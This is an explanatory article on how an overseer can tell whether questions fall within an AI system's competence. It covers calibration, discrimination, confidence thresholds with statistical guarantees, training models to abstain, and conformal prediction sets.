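# How an overseer can tell whether a question falls inside an AI system's competence

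## What it means for a question to be within a system's competence

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer almost any question fluently, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. An overseer, the person or body that decides whether to rely on a model's answers, therefore needs to know which questions the model handles reliably. A specialist can often judge an answer by reading it, but people tend to consult an adviser on matters they cannot judge themselves. In those cases the overseer needs other evidence that the question is within the system's competence. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and economists have all worked on this problem, mostly separately.

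Even the most accurate systems can still give wrong answers when they should decline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a standard test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It got 68% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

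### Competence depends on the stakes and the setup

A question is within a system's competence if the system, as deployed, is right on such questions often enough for the stakes.

An error rate that is acceptable for a search assistant may be intolerable in a pharmacy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. The acceptable error rate depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, which means declining the question or referring it to someone else.

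"Such questions" is the vaguest part of the definition. A question about a child's dose of a common drug is a medical question, a dosing question and a paediatric question, and the system may have a different record on each kind. This is known in statistics as the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. Even if the class is narrowed to one exact wording, a rate is still needed because results can vary between runs. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times, agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it all five times.

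"As deployed" matters because nobody uses a bare model. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what an evaluator must specify for a claim about capability to be meaningful: the version, any fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) by a developer, the settings, the tools, the computation budget, and whether people reach the model through a raw interface or an assistant. The prompt matters too. If any of these changes, the old test result describes a different system. The method of measurement can matter as much. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that the hallucination rate on the launch page, roughly the rate of false statements given as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, which suggests that the measurement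 had changed rather than the models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the wider point that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the runtime and the judge.

### Average accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 98% of the 800 routine ones and 60% of the 200 unusual ones. That makes 784 + 120 = 904 correct answers, an average accuracy of 90.4%. This average understates the system's accuracy on the routine questions and greatly overstates it on the unusual ones, which make up a fifth of the total but account for 80 of the 96 errors.

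A confidence score, meaning any number attached to a question or answer that is meant to rise with the chance of being right, might help the overseer. Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are right. Calibration alone isn't enough, however. If a system got 904 of 1,000 answers right and scored every one at 90.4%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer couldn't use the scores to decide which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6.

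The constant score lacks discrimination, the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The constant score gets 0.5. A system that attached 98% to routine answers and 60% to unusual ones would be just as well calibrated, but would get about 0.85. Halving both scores, to 49% and 30%, would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.85. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC for this reason, since the confidence that models state is often on the wrong scale but may still put answers in a useful order.

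If a score discriminates, an overseer can use it to make the system more reliable by having it answer fewer questions. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers, and the accepted error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system in the example abstains on every unusual question, its answer rate falls to 80% and its accepted error rate falls from 9.6% to 2%, but it also withholds 120 answers that would have been right.

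The loss of right answers can be much larger. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The published results they reviewed for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Some narrower systems do better. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a decision with a confidence attached, found values from 0.80 to 0.96, but some wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones, so a high score did not guarantee that any particular answer was right. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, but discrimination had improved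 less consistently. It had generally improved on a customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of current systems. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top net score in Artificial Analysis' test, 54. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers only 11% wrongly. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. If partial answers count as declined, its answer rate is about 63% and its accepted error rate about 7%. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are 90% and 24%. An overseer who can't easily check answers should probably prefer Carbon, but one who can might well prefer Fable.

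### Uneven reliability and the inspection paradox

In the worked example, the overseer knew which questions were unusual. Overseers usually don't have this information, and their own sense of difficulty is a poor substitute because AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern as a jagged frontier in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

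In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans uses a bridge to show how this unevenness affects a user who can't see it. The pylons are questions to which the system has the right answer, and the planks between them are answers it has to interpolate. Long planks sag more than short ones. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure.

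Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who arrives at a random point is more likely to land in a long interval than a short one because long intervals take up more room. For the same reason, passengers who turn up at random wait longer for irregular buses than the timetable's average gap would suggest. The experienced average equals the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 and the mean is 5, which again gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8.

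Gans's full model puts questions on a line. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, and the system has right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. The expected squared error at a distance *d* into a gap of length *X* is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at either end, largest in the middle, and *X*/6 on average. If the points fall purely at random, the coefficient of variation of the gap lengths is 1, and the user's average error is twice that of a gap of average length.

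More training data helps less than one might hope. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the full model, extra points scattered at random never increase the expected error at any question, and they lower the average, but the CV stays at 1 because the gaps get shorter while remaining just as uneven. To even them out, a developer has to target the longest ones. Gans shows that a new point helps most in the middle of the longest gap, and that the benefit grows as the square of the gap's length.

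Gans's model also lets us calculate how much users gain from seeing a system's local reliability. Users who can't see it have to accept the system for every task or for none. Users who could see the expected error on each question would rely on the system only where that error was tolerable, so they would always gain something from having it. When users without this information would just break even, Gans's formulas imply that users with it rely on the system for about 60% of tasks and gain, per task, about a third of what an error-free answer would be worth. Users who have to find out by trial where the system is reliable tend to learn slowly.

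It is less clear how far this applies to real systems. The error doubles relative to a test that gives each gap equal weight, but a test built from a random sample of users' actual questions would already count long gaps in proportion to their length. The model also assumes that questions are spread evenly along the line, whereas real questions and real training text both cluster on popular subjects. This clustering should reduce the penalty for an ordinary user, but less so for an overseer with specialised questions.

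### When the questions change

A record of which kinds of questions a system answers reliably can go out of date because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the questions or conditions in the system's tests and those in its current use.

Sometimes only the mix of questions changes, as when a tax helpline gets a rush of questions about penalties just after the filing deadline. If unusual questions rise from a fifth to a half of the total in the worked example, average accuracy drops from 90.4% to 79%, even though accuracy within each group stays the same. Sometimes new kinds of question arrive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source than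 the training or test data. The right answers can also change while the questions stay the same, as when a town lowers a speed limit. Finally, the conditions of use can change, as when a camera system trained on daytime pictures has to work at night.

Technical surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classify these cases by which probability distribution changes. For inputs *x* and right answers *y*, covariate shift changes *p*(*x*), how often each input appears, but not *p*(*y*|*x*), the right answer to each input. Label shift changes *p*(*y*), how often each answer is the right one, and concept shift changes *p*(*y*|*x*). Concept shift is especially hard for an overseer to detect because the questions can look the same as before.

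Safety engineers deal with distribution shift partly by writing down an operational design domain, the conditions under which their claims about a system hold. But a system isn't guaranteed to be competent on every input inside that domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that a traffic sign can belong to the domain and still be so rare in the training images that the system never learns it.

Shift also occurs in ordinary use. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared batches of real English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, random batches scored 0.96 against each other. Batches from different periods averaged 0.54, batches from different groups of users 0.61, and batches from different places only about 0.05. The researchers also fine-tuned small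 models on one group's prompts and tested them on another group's. These models lost 88% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on the second group's prompts. That figure is not a drop in accuracy, and because the models were small, it is weak evidence of how much a leading system's performance would fall.

### What an overseer has to go on

An overseer may have a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that were held back from training. One approach uses this set to test a confidence threshold below which the system doesn't answer. Another uses it to compute a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to include the right one with a stated probability. The share of prediction sets that contain the right answer is called their coverage. The standard coverage guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order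 carries no information, so a new question is as likely as any earlier one to be the hardest. A shift in the kind of questions asked can break that condition, so a third approach tries to detect whether the question itself is unlike the training data.

Others would ask the system whether it can answer, because they think its statements, or the internal activity behind them, carry information that no outsider has. Sceptics of self-report prefer to measure competence from outside. They test the system widely and build an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether the system will succeed on a question before it answers. Any outside test also depends on elicitation, which means getting the system to perform as well as it can, since a low score may only mean that the testers asked badly. Some researchers would instead check each answer, by whatever means a non-expert can manage, rather than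 predict competence.

These views differ on whether reliability measured on familiar questions carries over to new kinds of question, which are often the ones where an overseer most needs advice. They also differ on whether someone without the relevant expertise can make good use of the signals, however accurate they are.

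## Answering only above a tested confidence threshold

The oldest way to keep a system within its competence is to let it answer only when its confidence score is above a cut-off, which is chosen using questions with known answers. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. An overseer can use it without a theory of why the system fails, access to its inner workings, or even a particularly good confidence score.

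Suppose a clinic wants to use a language model for questions about drugs. It could take a thousand past questions that a pharmacist has answered, run the model on them, and count how often the model was right at each level of confidence. The pharmacist's expertise is needed only to mark this calibration set, so the person who later relies on the threshold doesn't need it. If the confidence score is a poor guide to accuracy, a properly tested threshold will make the system answer few questions, or none.

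### Setting the threshold from costs

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some too smudged to make out. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

Say that a wrong answer costs *C*, a referral to a person costs *r*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the system has a chance *p* of being right, answering costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and referring always costs *r*. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *r*, which rearranges to

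*p* > 1 − *r*/*C*.

Under Chow's rule, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *r*/*C*, where *C* is the loss from a wrong answer and *r* is the loss from a referral. The system's overall accuracy doesn't affect this threshold. With *C* = 100 and *r* = 5, the threshold is 95%. If the specialists are busy and *r* rises to 20, it falls to 80%.

Overseers often can't say how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to weigh a driving error against handing control back to the driver. An overseer can instead fix the answer rate and minimise errors, an alternative that Chow also considered, or set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa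 and Voracek, 2021) proves that both of these problems have the same kind of solution as the one in which the two outcomes can be weighed. The system answers when its chance of error is below some cut-off, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random, with a set probability, when it is exactly at the cut-off. If a system instead answered a question with a 10% chance of error and declined an equally common one with a 5% chance, swapping the two would reduce errors and leave the answer rate unchanged.

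The cut-offs can be very different, though. Take the earlier example of 800 routine questions with a 2% error rate and 200 unusual ones with a 40% error rate, and suppose the overseer wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. The routine questions produce only 16 errors, so the best rule under this limit also answers about 69 of the unusual questions, picked at random, although each of those answers has a 40% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule with a 95% threshold would refer all 200. Because a limit on the average error rate allows low error rates on easy questions to offset high ones on hard questions, an overseer who cares about each individual answer should set the threshold from costs where possible.

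The practical weakness of Chow's rule is that it needs the true value of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer. Later work mostly treats the score only as a ranking and uses the calibration set to measure the error rate at each cut-off.

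### The price of fewer errors

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, plot a selective system's answer rate against its error rate on the questions it answers. An overseer can use the curve to see what share of questions the system would leave unanswered to stay within a given error limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that sorted ImageNet photographs into categories, show a typical trade-off between answer rate and error rate. When the network answered for 96% of the photographs, about 25% of its answers were wrong. The error rate was 20% when it answered for 87% of them, 10% at 65%, 5% at 49%, and 1.6% at 26%. Reducing the error rate from 25% to 20% lowered the answer rate by only 9 points, while reducing it from 5% to 1.6% lowered the answer rate by 23 points, nearly half of the remaining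 answers.

If the confidence score were worthless, the error rate would stay flat as the system answered fewer questions, because the accepted answers would be no better than the rest. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a system that is right three times in four would make no errors once it answered only 75% of questions. ResNet-50 was still wrong on about 15% of the questions it answered at roughly that rate, so its score was useful but far from perfect.

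An overseer generally has to accept some error rate above zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied when a system can avoid errors entirely, in a favourable setting where one of the candidate classifiers is known to be perfect and the task is to find it from examples. The system can then avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate that fits the examples agrees. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of questions it must decline shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, even ones as simple as a straight line dividing two classes, the system can guarantee zero errors on some distributions of questions only by declining every question.

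### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A calibration set is only a sample, so if an overseer picks the lowest threshold at which 2% of the accepted calibration answers are wrong, the true error rate could easily be 3%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. Its inputs are a trained system, a score, a target error rate *r*\* and the small probability δ of missing that target that the overseer can tolerate.

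1. Run the system on the *m* calibration questions and sort them by score.
2. Take the score halfway down the list as a trial threshold, and count the accepted answers *n* and the errors among them *k*.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true accepted error rate from *n* and *k*.
4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold halfway towards the low-scoring end, so that the system answers more. Otherwise move it halfway towards the high-scoring end. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the remaining range each time, until about log₂ *m* thresholds have had a trial. For 1,000 questions that means ten.

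The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. It is the value *b* that solves

Σ (*n* choose *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing from *j* = 0 to *k*.

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers if the true error rate were *b*. The upper bound *b* is the error rate at which that chance is only δ. If the system made 5 errors in 500 accepted answers, its observed error rate is 1%, but with δ at 5% the upper bound is about 2.1%.

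When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, which gives the number of marked questions needed for a strict target. Certifying a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes 299 accepted answers with no mistakes, and certifying 0.1% takes about 3,000. A clinic with a thousand marked questions therefore cannot certify the 0.1% rate, however good the system is.

Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so with ten trials the chance that at least one is could be as high as 50%, and an overseer who wants a high answer rate will tend to choose a threshold whose bound is low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ by the number of trials. With ten trials, δ falls from 5% to 0.5% for each bound, and the bound for 5 errors in 500 rises from 2.1% to 2.8%. The halving search keeps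 this correction small by testing few thresholds. If the overseer tested all 1,000 possible thresholds and divided δ by 1,000, the bound for the same record would rise to about 4.0%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ at 0.1%, using half of each held-out set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, was harder, and with a 2% target the network answered only 21%. The test error stayed below the calculated bound in every run they report.

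The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a bad score the system must decline more questions to meet the same error limit. On ImageNet, when the network answered for 60% of the images, using its highest output as the score gave a 10% error rate. A score based on how much the output varied when random parts of the network were switched off gave an error rate of more than 20%.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate among accepted answers to new questions from the same source will be no higher than the calculated bound. This guarantee applies only to the overall rate, so the overseer can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is right. It no longer holds if the questions start coming from a different source.

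### Thresholds for language models

The same procedure works for a language model if each answer has a confidence score and there is a way to grade free-text answers. The scores can come from the model's stated confidence, its internal activity or the agreement between repeated answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question. They used ten answers per question and tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits.

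With a 5% error target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B answered 66% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong, down from 16.8% when it answered everything. Llama-3.1-8B, which got 27.1% wrong when it answered everything, answered 39% and got 4.1% of those wrong. For the weaker Vicuna-13B, no threshold passed in 86 of the 100 splits. An overseer learns from this that the model can't be certified at 5% with this score and this much data.

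The formula for the bound mattered a good deal. Dong and Shinnou compared the exact binomial bound with the simpler Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. For 5 errors in 500 answers, the Hoeffding bound is about 6.5%, three times the exact one. With the Hoeffding bound, they found no threshold for Llama-3.1-8B at the 5% target in any of the 100 splits.

However, their reported runs don't quite have the guarantee in the title. Their proof divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, which must be fixed in advance, but in the experiments they tried every score in the calibration set and left δ undivided. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and is valid if it stops at the first failure. Their printed algorithm instead continues to the end and keeps the last threshold that passes. In the 14 splits where Vicuna-13B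 did pass, its accepted error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. One would expect this from selecting lucky splits, although for most models the average stayed below the target.

A better confidence score can raise the answer rate while lowering the error rate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using a scoring rule equivalent to Chow's rule. For a required confidence τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is *p* − τ, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above τ.

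One study compared two ways of scoring a model's confidence in its answers. The baseline was the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, calibrated on 500 questions. The alternative was a learned selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict which were right. Both scored the same answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9%. The share of released answers that were wrong, pooled over both thresholds, fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the baseline released only two. On a second dataset, without recalibration, the selector still beat the baseline but scored worse than a system that always abstains.

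These figures also depend on how answers are marked. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed reference answer. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, with help from ChatGPT, they found 40 correct answers that the automatic marking had counted as errors. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after these corrections. But a threshold controls the error rate as measured by the marking, so lenient marking would be more dangerous than strict marking because the overseer would see an error rate lower than the real one.

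### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model to decline to answer, instead of filtering answers afterwards. TruthRL, a leading method for this, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models trained this way make fewer errors, which might suggest that they have learned the limits of their competence.

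Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that most of the gain comes from something else. They first point out that finding out which of two models abstains better requires comparing them at the same answer rate. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes fewer errors than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. The Artificial Analysis figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 don't allow such a comparison, since the two models' answer rates are far apart.

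At a fixed answer rate, a method can reduce errors in only two ways. It can answer better, or it can do better at picking which answers to withhold. Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it withholds 300 answers, 240 of which would have been wrong. The other 700 contain 160 errors, or 22.9%. If training also turns a net 35 of those errors into right answers, the rate falls to 17.9%, but the model is no better at recognising its mistakes. In general, with answer rate *c* and an original error rate *r*₀, the accepted error rate is

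*r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − *G*_d(1 − *c*)/*c*,

where *G*ₐ is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered, and *G*_d is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured both terms for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. When they used a crude score, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, 59% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. With semantic entropy, 84.6% would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. So a semantic entropy threshold on the untrained model was about as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL's remaining advantage was in *G*ₐ, which averaged about 5 percentage points.

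If that is right, a developer could train the model purely for accuracy and then add a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with TruthRL and two other methods of abstention training, R-Tuning and UCPO. The table shows accepted error rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Each row uses the answer rates of the model trained to abstain. Both thresholds use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

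| Abstention training | Model trained to abstain | Original model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training with a threshold has a small and uneven lead over TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. It was about 5 points better on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and slightly worse on average on the other two models. These results cover only short factual questions and small models, so a larger model might still learn something about its limits that a threshold would miss.

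The stronger argument for a threshold may be that an overseer can adjust it. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved its answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings, and each change required a new training run. Terven and colleagues also had trouble with this kind of training, and across their twelve runs no recipe was clearly best. One possible reason they give is that the training compares several sampled responses to the same question. If none of them abstains, a heavier penalty on answering lowers every score equally and has no effect on the comparison.

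An overseer should recalibrate the threshold whenever the developer updates the model. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most of all in Llama-3.1-8B, and that the probe remained reliable because they refitted it afterwards.

### Unequal error rates within the average

A tested threshold limits the average error rate over questions like those in the calibration set, but the error rate on some kinds of question can be far higher. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that raising the threshold can widen this gap. They tested classifiers on five image and text datasets in which the models were known to rely on misleading cues. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model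 can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. Diagnosis matters most for these patients, since many of them are still untreated.

Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, raising the threshold until the model answered only half the questions increased the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose more, from 77% to 95%. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

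Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve centred above zero, the remaining answers are mostly right. If the centre is below zero, meaning the model is wrong about the group more than half the time, the remaining answers are mostly confident mistakes, and raising the threshold lowers accuracy further. Even when the worst group's accuracy is above 50%, if its bell curve has the same shape as everyone else's but sits lower, its accuracy improves less than it would if the system spread the same numbers of right and wrong answers across the groups at random.

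Thresholds needn't have this problem if the underlying model is similarly accurate for each group. Jones and colleagues trained new models to minimise the error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error. Accuracy was then similar across groups before the threshold was raised, and raising it improved accuracy for all of them at similar rates, although small gaps remained in two of the five datasets. The method requires the developer to know the groups and label them in the training data.

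An overseer who can't retrain the model could calibrate a separate threshold for each group, each with its own guarantee. This also requires knowing which groups matter, and it takes many marked questions. A group that makes up 2% of a 5,000-question calibration set has only 100 questions. Even if the system answered all 100 correctly, the overseer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate for that group is below about 3%.

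## Guaranteed answer sets from conformal prediction

A confidence threshold gives the overseer one answer or none. Conformal prediction instead produces a prediction set, and the overseer chooses in advance how often the sets should include the right answer. A set with a single entry suggests that the question is within the system's competence, while one with nearly every possible answer shows that the system has ruled out little.

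Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues introduced conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 2005 book. Its supporters value how little it assumes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. The guarantee holds with a finite number of calibration questions, and the overseer needn't know how the model works or how accurate it is. The calibration questions and the new question only have to be exchangeable.

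### Building a set from 99 questions

Suppose each of the clinic's drug questions has four possible answers, a pharmacist has marked 99 of the questions, and the clinic wants sets that include the right answer 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, has three steps.

1. For each calibration question, take the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. The result is a score that is high when the model gave the right answer little weight.
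2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* calibration questions and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new question, score each of the four options as if it were the right answer, and keep those that score no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every option the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the model's probabilities are 93%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the set has one option. When they are 40%, 31%, 20% and 9%, it has three.

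The proof works by ranking the scores. The set includes the right answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the cut-off. Because the questions are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it and the 99 old scores are ordered from lowest to highest, leaving ties aside. It is within the cut-off if its rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90/100. For other values of *n* and α, the same reasoning shows that coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

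The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy, so the guarantee holds however bad the model is. But a bad model produces larger sets. If its probabilities were random noise, each option would be in the set 90% of the time, and the average set would contain 3.6 of the 4 options. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee always holds, but the score largely determines whether the sets are useful.

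The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the clinic might have drawn. With one particular set of 99 questions, long-run coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 questions, which narrows the range to roughly 88% to 92%. A clinic with only 99 can choose a more cautious cut-off instead. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) showed that the binomial calculation used to certify a threshold also works here. By that calculation, the clinic should use the 95th smallest score if it wants to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage.

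The coverage guarantee assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that sets often miss too many right answers when the subject of the questions changes. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were shown other models agreeing on a wrong answer.

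### Why a one-answer set can mislead

The natural way to use a prediction set is to act on the answer if there is only one and to consult a specialist if there are more. Hu and Su tested a published policy of this kind on the pooled predictions of four open language models. In normal conditions, with a 90% target, it acted on 44.6% of the questions. They also tried a score that adds up the candidates' probabilities, starting with the most likely, which Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for avoiding excess misses on hard questions. With that score the policy acted on only 4.5%, because nearly all the sets contained more than one answer.

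A more serious problem with the policy is that the guarantee doesn't apply to one-answer sets in particular. Suppose that, of 1,000 sets, 700 contain one answer and 90 of those answers are wrong. The other 300 contain several answers each, and 10 of them miss the right one. Coverage is exactly 90%, but an overseer who acts on the one-answer sets is right only 610 times out of 700, or 87% of the time. Larger sets are more likely to contain the right answer, so they can exceed the target while one-answer sets fall short of it.

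Sets with a single answer can fall further short of the coverage target when they are rarer. If a share *s* of all sets contain one answer and the overall miss rate is α, up to α/*s* of those answers could be wrong. With a 90% target, this is 14% when 70% of sets have one answer and 50% when 20% do. When 10% do, all of those answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

Set size also depends on the coverage target. Vovk applied the method to a spam filter that misclassified about 5% of messages, with a target of 95%. Averaged over eight runs, nearly 99% of the sets contained exactly one label, so an overseer could learn almost nothing from set size about which messages were hard. A one-answer set may therefore reflect a lenient target rather than competence on the question. About 1% of the sets were empty because neither label scored well enough, and an overseer should treat an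 empty set as a reason to abstain.

An overseer can avoid the trap by measuring the accuracy of one-answer sets directly, on marked questions that were not used to set the cut-off. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately for each size of set. If such a check found 90 errors in 700 one-answer sets, the binomial bound would put their true error rate below about 15%, with 95% confidence. The overseer is then certifying a rule for when to answer, much as with a confidence threshold. The sets are more useful on the other 300 questions in the example, where a threshold would give no answer but the sets provide a shortlist that contains the right answer 97% of the time.

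### Coverage on average and coverage for this question

Even if one-answer sets are accurate on average, the overseer usually wants to know about the question at hand. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average across all cases, from conditional coverage, which holds for each individual case.

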